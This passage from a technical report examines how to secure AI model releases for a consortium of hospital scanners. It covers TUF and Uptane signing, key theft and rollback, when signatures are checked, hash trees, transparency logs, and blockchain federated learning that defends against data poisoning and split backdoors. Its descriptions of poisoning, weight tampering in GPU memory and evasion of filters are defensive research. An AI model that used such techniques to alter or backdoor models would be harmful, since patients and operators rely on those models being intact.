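| Targets, snapshot and timestamp | Install any model | The thief needs a second targets key |
| Root | Replace every other key and install any model | The thief needs a second root key, and the two other holders can replace the stolen one |
| Uptane's Director | Choose among the approved releases for each scanner, or install anything on devices with partial verification | Little, because the keys are online |

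If each key has a probability p of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the probability that at least two of three keys are stolen is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For p = 1% this is about 0.03%, or roughly one thirty-fourth of the risk with a single key. The thefts may not be independent, however, because three keys in the same safe, or on three laptops with the same security flaw, may all be stolen at once. With a 2-of-3 threshold the office can also lose one key and still sign releases. For larger organisations, Uptane suggests 5 of 8 keys for the root role and 3 of 4 for targets.

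The targets row depends on how the office runs its server. If a program automatically signs new snapshot and timestamp files for every upload, a thief with the targets key and permission to upload can get the other two signatures without stealing their keys.

PyPI accepts more risk than the consortium needs to. Developers expect their packages to be available immediately, so *PEP 458* keeps the keys that approve individual packages online, along with the snapshot and timestamp keys. An attacker who takes over the server holding these keys can distribute malicious packages until the office holding the root keys reacts or an offline-signed file expires. The consortium publishes a release only every few months, so it can wait a day while two people fetch their offline keys.

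To replace a stolen key, the root key holders sign a new root file that lists a different key. Scanners fetch the file at their next check and stop accepting the old key. This also works for root keys, because the new file is signed with enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones for scanners to verify each root file against the previous one, starting from the list they received at the factory. In Uptane, a vehicle checks the Image repository for a new root file only if it has something to install. After a theft, Uptane therefore recommends sending a dummy release that differs only in its version number.

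In a fast-forward attack, someone who has stolen the timestamp and snapshot keys sets the counters to a very high number, so that every later genuine release looks like a rollback. Scanners recover by deleting their stored timestamp and snapshot files whenever the root file replaces those keys.

None of this helps if a thief steals enough root keys to meet the threshold. A critic in the Python developers' discussion of *PEP 458* objected that there is no recovery from such a theft. The TUF specification largely supports that objection and advises assuming that the attackers have already installed malware, so in the consortium a technician would have to visit every scanner.

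A member of Python's security response team raised another objection in the *PEP 458* discussion. This person knew of nobody who had corrupted PyPI's stored files in a way that TUF would detect, whereas people uploaded malicious packages through ordinary accounts every day. Unlike PyPI, the consortium does not let strangers publish releases, but devices would still accept a poisoned model that the office approved in good faith.

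### Stolen logins

With keyless signing, an attacker who takes over the engineer's account for an hour can sign a malicious model, and its signature remains valid after the engineer recovers the account. The office could tell scanners to stop accepting this account, but they would then also reject the engineer's genuine releases until someone signed those again under another identity. If their software allows it, scanners could instead reject only signatures that the public log recorded after the takeover, which would be less disruptive.

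TUF makes a stolen login less dangerous. A scanner that installs only files on the targets list would refuse the attacker's model despite its valid signature, unless the stolen login also gives access to the targets keys.

### Scanners that have been offline

Some developers doubt that expiry dates are worth the trouble. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular re-signing they require by far the most controversial part of TUF, and the threat it addresses "pretty narrow". Expiry dates cause the most trouble for devices that are often offline. If a rural clinic's scanner is offline for six weeks, its stored timestamp will expire long before it reconnects.

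This need not stop the clinic from working. Uptane recommends that a device still start with a valid file when its metadata has expired, and apply the dates only to new installations. Under the same rule, the clinic's scanner would keep using release 7, including its flaw, even after the release was withdrawn, so the office needs another way to warn the staff. When the scanner reconnects, it fetches all the root files it missed, one after another. For this reason, *PEP 458* forbids PyPI to delete old root files.

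A technician could also bring release 8 on a USB stick, which Uptane allows for cars. The metadata on the stick must still be valid on arrival, so a timestamp that expires after a day leaves the technician one day to get there. The office could issue timestamps that last a month, but an attacker could then hide a new release for a month before anybody noticed. Uptane suggests that the Director's timestamp, snapshot and targets files expire after about a day and root files after a year.

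All of this depends on the scanner's clock being correct. If the clock is fast, the scanner rejects valid metadata, and if it is slow, the scanner accepts expired metadata. Uptane describes a time server that solves this. The device sends the server a new token, and the server returns the token and the current time in a signed message. An attacker cannot replay an old message, because it would contain the wrong token. The TUF specification still lists wrong clocks among its open questions.

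### Going back on purpose

Sometimes the office itself needs to reinstall an earlier release. For example, if release 8 fails on scans of children, doctors may want release 7 back within hours, but the counters that stop an attacker from reinstalling release 7 also stop the office.

The office can solve this by signing the old weights under a new release number. It lists the files of release 7 as release 9, with a higher release counter than release 8, and raises the metadata counters as usual. The hashes stay the same, but scanners accept the files as new and then refuse to go back to release 8. An attacker cannot do the same without the targets keys.

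Uptane also describes an easier method, in which the publisher never raises the release counters, so that all versions are interchangeable. It advises against this, because anyone who took over the Director could then install any old release still in the Image repository. Signing the old model under a new number is safer but slower, since two of the three key holders have to be reachable and decide whether the old model is better. Joyner, McCune and colleagues warn in *Design for Recovery* that going back to a stable version may reintroduce security flaws. Here, release 9 would again miss tumours near the edge of the scan.

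### Use with AI models

Two brief searches found no system from 2025 or 2026 that uses TUF or Uptane to control which version of a model a device installs. The OMS signing tool can use TUF to fetch the settings that determine which Sigstore service it trusts, according to its documentation, *model transparency*. This protects the keys for checking a signature, but does not let a scanner determine which release is current. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), a design for registries of AI packages, suggests that operators could add TUF within a single registry.

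Thistle's *Securing AI Models on Edge Devices* describes a commercial service that signs models at release and verifies them on the device, with the private keys in Google's key-management service. Each signature includes a timestamp, which is useful for an audit. But a device can't tell from a timestamp or a version number alone whether a newer release exists.

Adapting TUF to models would probably not require a new protocol. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1* adapts TUF to software tools by adding its own fields to the signed targets file and leaving counters, expiry dates and key replacement to TUF. The consortium could add fields for scanner type and the regulator's clearance in the same way.

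Signed releases are harder to apply to models that change on the device. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a security analysis of the models on Apple's devices, found eleven model files marked as updatable. Apple's format lets a training program on the device replace such weights, for instance to adapt the model to the user. According to the analysis, without signature checks this personalisation looks the same as tampering at the file level. A targets list would not solve this, because the publisher cannot list the hash of weights that do not exist yet. The publisher could keep the locally trained part in a separate file and sign only the shared part, but an attacker could then focus on the unsigned file.

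## When are signatures checked in practice, and what does checking cost?

A signature protects a scanner only if something checks it. Some large publishers now sign their models but mostly leave the checking to users. Delay can be an obstacle because a check has to read every byte of the model, but checking at the right moment avoids most of that delay.

### Who signs

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its public collection, the NGC Catalog. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, this made the catalog the first major model hub to offer signatures. NVIDIA signs each model after training, optimisation and packaging, just before publication.

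It is less clear whether Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, has adopted model signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) states in one place that Kaggle has integrated it, but otherwise describes a prototype and an experiment. In the prototype, the hub signed each model automatically during upload, under the identity of the uploader's account. Publishers had nothing new to learn, but if a model had been altered between the training computer and the hub, the hub would have signed the altered version. Sigstore has proposed that the training program sign the model first, then upload it with the signature.

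Gan and Ghodsi mention only checksums (hashes used to detect changes) for Hugging Face, another large hub, where publishers may include them in a model's description. They add that users have no certain way to verify such descriptions. A publisher can also sign models without a hub's help, as IBM does with its Granite models. IBM still labels this feature experimental and warns that later changes may break it.

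### Who checks

NVIDIA's software for running models, NIM, compares checksums automatically when it downloads a model, but it does not verify the signature. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes a separate procedure for that, in which the user looks up a 64-character identifier, finds the matching version in the catalogue, downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs the OMS tool.

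This procedure has two weaknesses. The user downloads a new copy of the model into a separate folder and verifies that copy, rather than the one NIM is running. The certificate comes from the same download service as the model and the signature, so an attacker who controlled the service could replace all three.

Many organisations run models on Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops programs across a group of servers. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines how models reach those servers. Usually, a small helper program downloads the weights each time a new copy of the model starts. Kubernetes can refuse to start a program whose signature is wrong, but it decides before the helper downloads anything. The program may therefore pass a strict check and then load unchecked weights.

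Kliukovkin writes that publishers have begun to sign models but that enforcement on the download path "remains manual". He reviewed the available tools but did not survey organisations, so he cannot say how many verify models by hand or with their own scripts. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* supports his account of the tools, which leave users to enforce verification.

Sigstore has an add-on for Kubernetes that verifies a model before a program can use it, but only if an administrator has labelled the program. If the administrator forgets the label, the program starts without a check. Red Hat includes the add-on in one of its products.

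Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into the download helper of KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes. In strict mode, the model would not start if the signature was wrong or missing, or if the checking program crashed. An attacker who controlled the storage could therefore keep the model from starting by deleting the signature, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. The policy would also name the expected model and, where available, its version, since otherwise any model from the same signer would pass. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when he published the study in July 2026.

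### At download, at loading or while running

CoSAI recommends checking a model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. The first check detects a file that someone replaced at the download site or on the network. The second also detects changes made to the file on the device's disk.

Suppose a scanner verifies release 7 on 1 March, and on 10 April a technician edits the installed file. A scanner that checks only at download will never detect the edit, but one that checks at loading will detect it the next time it starts. If it restarts every morning, the altered model can be in use for at most a day. However, a restart does not always trigger a new check. On Kubernetes, the download helper does not run again if only the main program restarts, so Kliukovkin warns that the program may reuse files last checked at the first start.

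Even when a program checks a model at loading, an attacker can also change the model after the check and before its use, which security researchers call a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes this attack, but the paper's own sample code is vulnerable to it. The code reads the file to compute the hash and then reads it from disk again to load the model, so an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. The loading program should read the file once and load the model from the same bytes it hashed.

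A device could also repeat the check while the model is running. If it checks every hour, an altered file can go unnoticed for up to an hour, and an attacker who restores the original before each check may never be noticed. Rehashing the file on disk also does not detect changes to the copy in memory.

### Changes in memory

Large models usually run on a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) made a small model give a false answer by changing its weights in GPU memory, without changing the file on disk. They work for a company that sells tools to detect such changes. Their demonstration does not show how common the attack is.

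The attacker does not have to change the model or the program that loads it. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) covers an October 2026 report by the security firm Eclypsium. Eclypsium says that a running model depends on an operating system, graphics drivers, memory controllers and firmware (software built into hardware), and that an attacker who compromises any of these might be able to bias the model. One example is a coding model that starts to recommend unsafe software components. Eclypsium considers the host machine and its operating system the easiest target.

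A check run on a compromised machine may give a false result. An attacker who controls the scanner's operating system can make it report that every hash matches, or show the checking program the original file and load the altered one. Kliukovkin therefore lists the server among the components his design must trust, and Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's machine is secure. Avoiding these assumptions requires hardware that can report which software is running (remote attestation).

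### The cost of reading a model twice

Kliukovkin measured what hashing adds to a download. He used a rented server with eight processor cores, 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to about 125 MB per second. The test files were 2, 14 and 140 GB, the sizes of language models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. They contained a tiny real model and random data, since only the number of bytes matters for delivery. The server downloaded the files from a source on the same machine, so differences in internet speed could not distort the results.

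| Size | Download only | SHA-256 during download | SHA-256 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download changed the time by less than 0.1%, because one processor core could compute the hash faster than the data arrived. Hashing afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, for the largest file (140 GB). The 14 GB file fitted into the server's memory after the download, but the 140 GB file did not, so the server had to read it from disk again. At full speed, this disk needs close to 20 minutes to read 140 GB. A faster disk would make the second pass much shorter, so the 53% is not a general figure for the time that verification adds.

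Kliukovkin timed only the hash comparison, not the signature check, which does not depend on the size of the model but can require contacting an outside service. The result also favours checking at download, when the data is already passing through the processor. A check at loading gets the same benefit only if the program hashes the data while loading it.

His other timings show why operators may resist a check at every start. When a server already had the 140 GB file stored in the right form, the fastest method produced a first prediction 11.7 seconds after the start. Downloading the file again took 40.7 minutes. Reading 140 GB from this disk would take about 18 minutes, so the quick start cannot have included a new hash of the whole file. Hashing it at every start would remove most of the advantage of keeping the file on the server.

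### Hashing in parallel

A GPU can shorten the hashing itself. The largest model tested with Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, was GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.6 billion parameters that takes up 8.6 GB. Hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. In SHA-256 and many similar functions, each step needs the result of the previous one, so a GPU's thousands of small computing units cannot share the work of a single chain of steps.

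Sentry uses a hash tree (also called a Merkle tree) to divide the work. It cuts the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, about a million of them for GPT2-XL, and hashes all the blocks independently. Then it joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves their number. After about 20 rounds a single hash is left, the root. With four blocks M₁ to M₄ and a hash function h, the calculation is:

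root = h( h( h(M₁), h(M₂) ), h( h(M₃), h(M₄) ) )

Changing one weight in M₃ changes the hash of M₃, the hash of the pair, and the root. A computer that has stored the other hashes needs to recompute only these three. Gan and Ghodsi's fastest version reads the weights directly from GPU memory and needs 54 MB of extra space for GPT2-XL. A simpler version first copies all the weights into one continuous block of memory, which takes another 8.6 GB.

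Sentry also offers an additive hash, which replaces the tree with a sum:

H = h(1, M₁) + h(2, M₂) + … + h(k, Mₖ) (mod q)

"Mod q" means that the sum wraps around to zero when it reaches q. As a toy example, suppose q = 10 and three blocks have the hashes 7, 5 and 9. The sum is 21, so H is 1. If the second block's hash changes to 8, the computer subtracts 5 from H and adds 8 to get 4, without reading the other blocks. Each block's position goes into its hash because a sum is the same in any order, and an attacker could otherwise rearrange the blocks without changing H.

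Real additive hashes use long lists of numbers rather than single digits. Sentry's lists have 32 numbers of 16 bits each, whereas the standard 16-bit version of the Facebook design it follows has 1,024. Shorter lists make it far easier for an attacker to find different blocks with the same sum. The tree does not have this weakness, so it is the safer choice for the consortium's releases.

The additive hash is more useful for training data because training programs shuffle it. Sentry adds up the hashes of the images as they arrive, in any order, and compares the total with a signed value at the end. It can keep a separate total for each source when a dataset combines several. On a set of small images, with 32 in each batch, checking took 41% of the data-loading time on an ordinary processor and 13% with Sentry. The result comes only after all the images have gone through, so the program may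 already have trained on altered ones.

### How much a GPU helps

Sentry reports a GPU speedup of up to 269 times over a CPU, for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA3. With SHA-256, the speedup on the same GPU was between 1.1 and 30 times, depending on the model and the method. It was smaller because modern Intel and AMD processors have special instructions for SHA-256, which made the CPU baseline faster. On a data-centre GPU, the SHA-256 speedup reached 52 times.

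Even these smaller gains matter only if hashing is the bottleneck in loading the model. On Kliukovkin's server, the disk read data more slowly than a single processor core could hash it, so using a GPU would have saved almost no time. Sentry makes more sense in a data centre with very fast storage, especially if the weights travel directly from storage to GPU memory, because checking them on the CPU would mean diverting them from that path. Sentry hashes the weights after they reach the GPU, so it also detects changes made between a check on the disk and the transfer, but not changes made later while the model is running.

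To support this method, the office would have to list the root of the file's hash tree in the manifest it signs, and it could list the ordinary SHA-256 hash as well. The two values differ for the same file, so a scanner cannot compare the root with a manifest that lists only ordinary hashes.

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel propose a similar system for GPUs from different manufacturers. They claim that it cuts the verification of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. They put the connection between main memory and the GPU at 32 GB per second, so the transfer alone would take about three seconds. They also claim that verification takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which could be true only for data already in GPU memory. For models too large for GPU memory, they suggest hashing one piece at a time and building the tree from the pieces. Their design leaves hardware proof that the GPU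 performed the check for a future version.

### What this means for small devices

Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs. Systems with other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, have to hash models on the CPU, as would most phones, cameras and wearable sensors. The models on these devices are often small. A sensor that hashes 50 MB per second would need 0.4 seconds for a 20 MB model, which is acceptable at every start. A phone that hashes 500 MB per second would need 8 seconds for a 4 GB language model, which users would notice each time they opened the app.

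Kliukovkin's result suggests that even a slow device should hash a release while downloading it, since a mobile connection is usually slower than the processor. For later checks, the device could use a hash tree and verify each block when it reads it. It could then start the model without hashing the whole file first, although it would still have to hash and check every block it read. With a million blocks, checking one requires about 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes, in addition to the block and the signed root. Linux's dm-verity already does this for whole disk partitions, and Android uses it to protect its system files.

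The device needs to store both the signed root and the checking program securely, because an attacker who can replace the program does not need to break the hash.

### What laws and official guidance ask for

Laws mostly require protection against tampering and leave the method to the manufacturer. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the measures must also address poisoned training data and pre-trained components. The article does not mention hashes or signatures, and signatures alone would not satisfy the part about poisoning. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which probably includes the consortium's scanners.

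The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is closer to what signing provides, because it requires connected products to protect stored and transmitted data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes, and to report corruption. Manufacturers must also distribute security fixes securely. A model's weights would fall under these duties whether they count as data or as part of a program. Most of the duties apply from 11 December 2027. The act excludes devices that EU medical-device law covers, so it would apply to a smart camera with a federated model but not to a hospital scanner.

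Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is more specific about models. Under it, developers should release hashes of the model components they share so that recipients can verify them. This is a modest requirement compared with the consortium's signed manifest. ETSI, a European standards body, used the code as the basis for its specification TS 104 223 and then for the European standard EN 304 223.

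US federal law requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to plan for security flaws and provide patches. The Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025) recommends that devices verify signatures or similar codes on their software and on its version number, which also helps against rollback attacks. It also recommends protecting the integrity of code while it runs. The guidance refers to software and firmware in general, so a manufacturer that verified its program but not the model's weights would follow the wording more than the purpose.

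*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US agencies NSA and CISA and several foreign partners, recommends checks at an earlier stage: hashes to detect changes to data in storage and in transit, and digital signatures to authenticate each trusted revision of a dataset. In the consortium, every hospital could sign its collection of scans before training and check the signature before each round. This would detect scans relabelled after the signing, but not scans that someone at hospital 13 had relabelled before it.

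## What does a public log or a blockchain add to a signature?

Suppose an attacker blackmails enough of the office's key holders into signing a special release 8 that labels one politician's scans "clear", whatever they show. The attacker sends it only to hospital 9, where the scanner installs it because its signature and TUF metadata are valid. The other 19 hospitals receive the ordinary release 8. Nobody compares the two files, so the attack goes unnoticed. Hospital 9 cannot tell from the signature whether the others have the same file, nor can the rest of the office tell from it what the office's keys have signed.

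The attack becomes much riskier if scanners accept only releases on a public list that nobody can secretly edit. Scanners refuse the special release if it isn't on the list, and if it is, everyone can see that there are two versions of release 8. A transparency log is a list of this kind run by a single operator, and a blockchain is one that several parties keep together.

### Proofs from a hash tree

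A hash tree over the log's entries, like the one Sentry uses for the blocks of a model, lets a scanner check one release without downloading the whole log.

Take a small log with the consortium's first seven releases. Each entry contains a release number and the hash of the manifest. Let h₁ to h₇ be the hashes of the entries, h₁₂ the hash of h₁ and h₂ together, and so on. The operator computes:

h₁₂₃₄ = h(h₁₂, h₃₄)

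h₅₆₇ = h(h₅₆, h₇)

root = h(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇)

The operator then signs the root and the number of entries to produce a checkpoint. The layout follows *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), the specification for public logs of website certificates. Before hashing, one byte is added in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes, so that an attacker cannot pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

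An inclusion proof contains the hashes needed to compute the root from one entry. For release 7 these are h₅₆ and h₁₂₃₄. The scanner computes h₇ itself, combines it with h₅₆ to get h₅₆₇, and combines that with h₁₂₃₄ to get the root. If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, release 7 is in the log.

The proof stays small, as it does for the blocks of a model. For a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, it consists of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total, while the full list of entry hashes would take 33.5 MB.

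A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose a hospital saved the root h₁₂₃₄ when the log had four entries. The operator now sends h₅₆₇, and the hospital hashes h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇ together and checks that the result matches today's root. If the operator had since replaced the entry for release 2, it would have to break the hash function to produce a valid proof. Going from three entries to seven takes four hashes, because three entries do not fill a complete branch of the tree. According to Laurie and colleagues, a proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. For 1,048,576 entries, that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

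Neither proof shows that a release is current. Valsorda points out in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that an inclusion proof cannot rule out a later entry under the same name. Scanners therefore still need TUF's counters and expiry dates.

### Two versions of one log

A dishonest operator can create a split view by keeping two logs, one with the special release 8 that only hospital 9 sees and one without it that everyone else sees. Each log has a valid root and grows consistently, so every proof succeeds. Laurie and colleagues concede that their specification does not prevent split views and that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

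The operator takes a risk, because both checkpoints carry its signature. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* notes that signing every root makes misbehaviour undeniable. But somebody has to see both checkpoints. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for IT security, lists several ways to arrange that, including witnesses and "gossip", in which users pass checkpoints to one another.

A witness is an independent party that countersigns checkpoints. It keeps the last checkpoint it signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two, so an honest witness never signs both versions in a split view. Valsorda built a directory of encryption keys whose users require signatures from two of three witnesses, which added less than a second of delay.

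The witnesses help only if the scanners and the people reading the log rely on some of the same ones. If a scanner requires signatures from k of n witnesses and a reader requires m, the two sets share at least k + m − n witnesses, and each of these would have to sign both versions of the log. If both require two of three, a single dishonest witness could be enough for a split view. If the reader requires all three, the operator needs two dishonest witnesses. In Valsorda's larger example, devices require 3 of 10 witnesses, so readers need signatures from at least 8 to guarantee an overlap. With 7, the two sets might not overlap. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, another log project, says the operator could then show each group of witnesses a completely different tree without anyone noticing.

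Independent witnesses are still scarce. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world run 15 small devices built to act as witnesses, but one team at Google is behind all of them, so the consortium should not count them as 15 independent parties. Witnesses also do not check the content of the entries, so they would countersign a log that openly listed the special release 8.

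### Someone has to read the entries

Rekor is the public log that Sigstore uses for keyless signatures. Each release's signature file contains Rekor's inclusion proof, so a scanner can check the proof without contacting Rekor. Sigstore aims to keep the log available 99.5% of the time, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. During an outage, the office could not sign new releases this way, but scanners could still verify existing ones.

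Even with a public log, an insider with access to the office's account can release a model as if the office had signed it. But the insider cannot hide the signature from the office, provided that scanners require a log entry. Sigstore therefore goes too far when it writes that logging model signatures helps with monitoring, so that a rogue insider cannot release models under the company's signature.

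The office will notice an unexpected entry in the log only if it checks. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that a log helps people spot unexpected entries but does not keep malicious ones out. The security firm has been preparing rekor-monitor for general use. This program checks that nobody has altered old entries and searches new ones for a chosen identity, such as the office's account. In December 2025 users still had to run the program themselves, and Trail of Bits named a hosted alert service as a possible next step.

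According to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*, Purdue University also monitors Rekor, but it checks only that the log remains append-only. An outsider could do little more, because only the office knows which releases it meant to sign.

An alert may also come too late, for example if an attacker signs a model at 2:00, a scanner installs it at 2:30 and the office's monitor runs at 3:00. The consortium could have scanners wait a day after a release enters the log before installing it. That would give the office time to withdraw a malicious release through TUF, but it would also delay urgent fixes by a day. *Contrasting Transparent Logs and The Update Framework* (Kuppusamy and Moore, 2020) recommends combining logs with TUF for a similar reason. Logs are better for audits by outsiders, and TUF is better at limiting the damage from a stolen key and recovering from it.

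Readers of the log also have to search for the same name that scanners accept. Valsorda's directory converts all email addresses to lower case because their owners are unlikely to monitor every capitalisation. If a scanner accepted any account at the office's domain, the office would have to monitor every account there.

Built-in witnessing was one of the promised benefits of Rekor's second version. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that version 2 stores the log as static files, which are cheaper to serve, and handles entries in batches, which makes signing take a few seconds longer. Sigstore planned to make version 2 the default but has since decided to keep version 1 for the foreseeable future. Version 2 would break some older programs, as will the coming switch to quantum-resistant signatures, and the project hopes to limit the disruption. Publishers can still opt in, and NVIDIA's *Rekor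 v2 Signing* documents a project that has done so.

A publisher can also record a release in several logs run by different operators, and scanners can require entries in two of them. The software must count distinct logs rather than entries. Docker's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a verifier that counted entries, so one compromised log could satisfy a rule that required several.

### What a blockchain changes

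Witnesses can catch an operator that rewrites a log, but they cannot make the operator add an entry. This is a minor problem for releases, since the office decides what to release. It matters more when hospitals want to record things about one another, such as which updates each of them sent and which ones the server left out. An operator that runs both the server and the log could omit the entries that show its own misconduct.

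In a blockchain, several parties keep copies of the list and add entries in blocks. Each block contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old block would change all later hashes. A consensus protocol determines which block comes next, so the parties can agree on the entries and their order even if they distrust one another.

In a permissioned blockchain, known members vote on each block. The usual protocols can tolerate f dishonest members out of n if n is at least 3f + 1. With 20 hospitals, f can be at most 6, and a block needs 14 votes. Two conflicting blocks cannot both be accepted, because any two groups of 14 have at least 14 + 14 − 20 = 8 hospitals in common. At most six of these are dishonest, so at least two honest hospitals would have to vote for both blocks, which the protocol forbids. If the dishonest hospitals refuse to take part, the 14 honest ones can still approve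 new blocks.

Anyone can join a public blockchain such as Ethereum, so an attacker could register as thousands of members. These blockchains therefore base influence on computing power or on the amount of the chain's currency that someone has committed, rather than giving each member one vote. Users normally pay a fee for each entry.

Hinds and Torres-Arias, in *sigstore, blockchain vs transparency logs*, explain why Sigstore did not use a blockchain. They wanted signing to be free and to spare developers from looking after long-lived keys, which a blockchain would have required again. They also worried that someone might gain a majority of the currency or the computing power. They accept that blockchains have a clear advantage in being decentralised, but doubt that they stay so in practice. Many applications reach Ethereum through the same few commercial gateways. After hackers stole from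 an investment fund called the DAO, Ethereum's developers changed the chain's rules to reverse the theft. So the people who run an append-only ledger can still change it if enough of them agree.

### Hashes on the chain, weights elsewhere

In the ordinary design, every voting member stores the whole ledger, so keeping models on a blockchain takes a lot of storage. If release 7 is 100 MB and 20 hospitals each record a full model every round, the ledger grows by 2 GB a round. After 100 rounds, each hospital stores 200 GB and the consortium stores 4,000 GB in total. The hashes of the same 2,000 models take up 64 kB.

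*LiFeChain* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares ledger sizes in a network with 20 clients. After ten training tasks, a ledger storing complete models exceeded 132 GB with one learning method and 211 GB with another. The paper's own design stores hashes and short indexes, and its ledger stayed below 100 MB.

A hash can confirm that a file matches the one somebody recorded, but it cannot restore the file. If nobody kept hospital 13's client update from round 40, an investigator cannot recover it from the hash on the chain. Valsorda advises saving the original before logging its hash, because readers of the log cannot tell whether an operator has lost a missing file or is hiding it. He also prefers logging hashes to logging raw content, because nobody can delete an entry later and a user could permanently plant offensive text in the log. Hospitals have a similar reason not to log raw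 client updates, which can reveal information about the patients whose data produced them.

### From BlockFL to Swarm Learning

BlockFL, which Kim, Park and colleagues proposed in 2018, was one of the first designs to replace the federated server with a blockchain. Phones send their updates to computers called miners, which exchange them and compete to solve a computational puzzle. The winner adds a block with all the updates, and each phone downloads the block and computes the new shared model itself. Phones earn rewards according to how much data they trained on, so miners compare the claimed amount with the training time. This can expose a phone that exaggerates the size of its dataset, but not one that trained on poisoned data for a plausible length of time.

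A hard puzzle also makes everyone wait for the next block, but with an easy one, two miners often finish at about the same time and the network has to discard one of their blocks. Much of the BlockFL paper is about finding the best rate for producing blocks.

Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues brought the idea to medicine with Swarm Learning, presented in *Nature* in 2021. They built classifiers for leukaemia, tuberculosis, Covid-19 and lung disease using more than 16,400 records of gene activity in blood and more than 95,000 chest X-rays. The joint models did better than those that single sites trained alone. Swarm Learning uses a permissioned blockchain but does not store the weights on it. A program on the chain admits new members and periodically chooses a different leader to merge the members' weights. No hospital is permanently in charge, but the chain does not check the quality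 of members' weights.

Chen and colleagues compare nine of the many designs that followed. Seven let the servers check the clients and the other two let the clients check the servers, but none does both.

### LiFeChain

LiFeChain is for devices, such as cameras and sensors, that learn one task after another and reuse what they learned. Poisoning is especially persistent in such a system because a device may store a corrupted model and use it again months later. LiFeChain runs on Hyperledger Fabric, open-source software for permissioned blockchains, and replaces the single server with a committee of servers.

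In each round one of these servers, the primary, collects the clients' models. It scales down any that are much larger than the median and scores each by how closely its direction matches the others. It then averages the highest-scoring half. The remaining servers check its work and vote, and the result counts only if it gets about two-thirds of the votes.

The committee records two kinds of block. A client block lists each accepted model's hash, task and round, and an index for retrieving it. A server block contains the hash of the new shared model, the names of the clients that contributed and the root of a hash tree over their models. An auditor can later use an inclusion proof to show that a particular client's model went into a particular round.

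Chen and colleagues simulated six committee servers on one machine, with artificial network delays, and required four signatures out of six. Confirming a round took 4 to 6 seconds with 20 clients and 7 to 13 seconds with 100, depending on the learning method. Training took up most of each round, so the blockchain added little to its length.

When 4 of the 20 clients were malicious and trained on wrong labels, the accuracy of the unprotected method fell to about 12% on a standard set of images. With LiFeChain, accuracy stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of a run without an attack.

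This result comes from the scoring rule, because the vote only confirms that the primary applied the rule correctly. Chen and colleagues write that blockchain consensus is "blind to the quality" of client updates. Their filter also misses some malicious models. About 17% entered the average under an attack designed to get past unknown filters, and about 4% did when the malicious clients split a backdoor among themselves. With four such clients, that is roughly one poisoned model every six rounds, and honest servers would vote for each of them.

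The filter discards half the models in every round, so even if it catches all 4 malicious clients, it also drops 6 of the 16 honest ones. A children's hospital, whose scans differ from everyone else's, might be dropped repeatedly. In Chen and colleagues' test with wrong labels, the worst-off honest clients still did better with the filter, but only compared with using a badly poisoned model.

### FIDELIS

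In *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025), all the clients vote instead of a committee. They first have to agree on a "judge", a small model that detects suspicious client updates.

1. Each client trains the initial model on a public dataset and records how the gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights, behave from batch to batch. It condenses them into 45 statistics and repeats the process to collect more examples.

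2. From these examples it trains an isolation forest, a common method for finding outliers. This is its candidate for the judge.

3. Every client tests every candidate on clean data and votes to pass or fail it. The clients encrypt their votes and decrypt only the totals, so a malicious client cannot adapt its vote to the others. The candidate with the most votes becomes the judge for the whole training run.

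4. In each round, every client runs every client update past the judge and records the verdicts in a signed block. An update needs more than half of the votes to enter the average.

Carney and colleagues tested this on pictures of cats and dogs with 50, 100 and 150 clients. A quarter of the clients were malicious and relabelled dogs as cats in 35% of their data. After the first few passes through the data, the judge caught 95% to 100% of the malicious updates. In a separate test, the shared model stayed above 98% accuracy when up to 35% of the clients were malicious.

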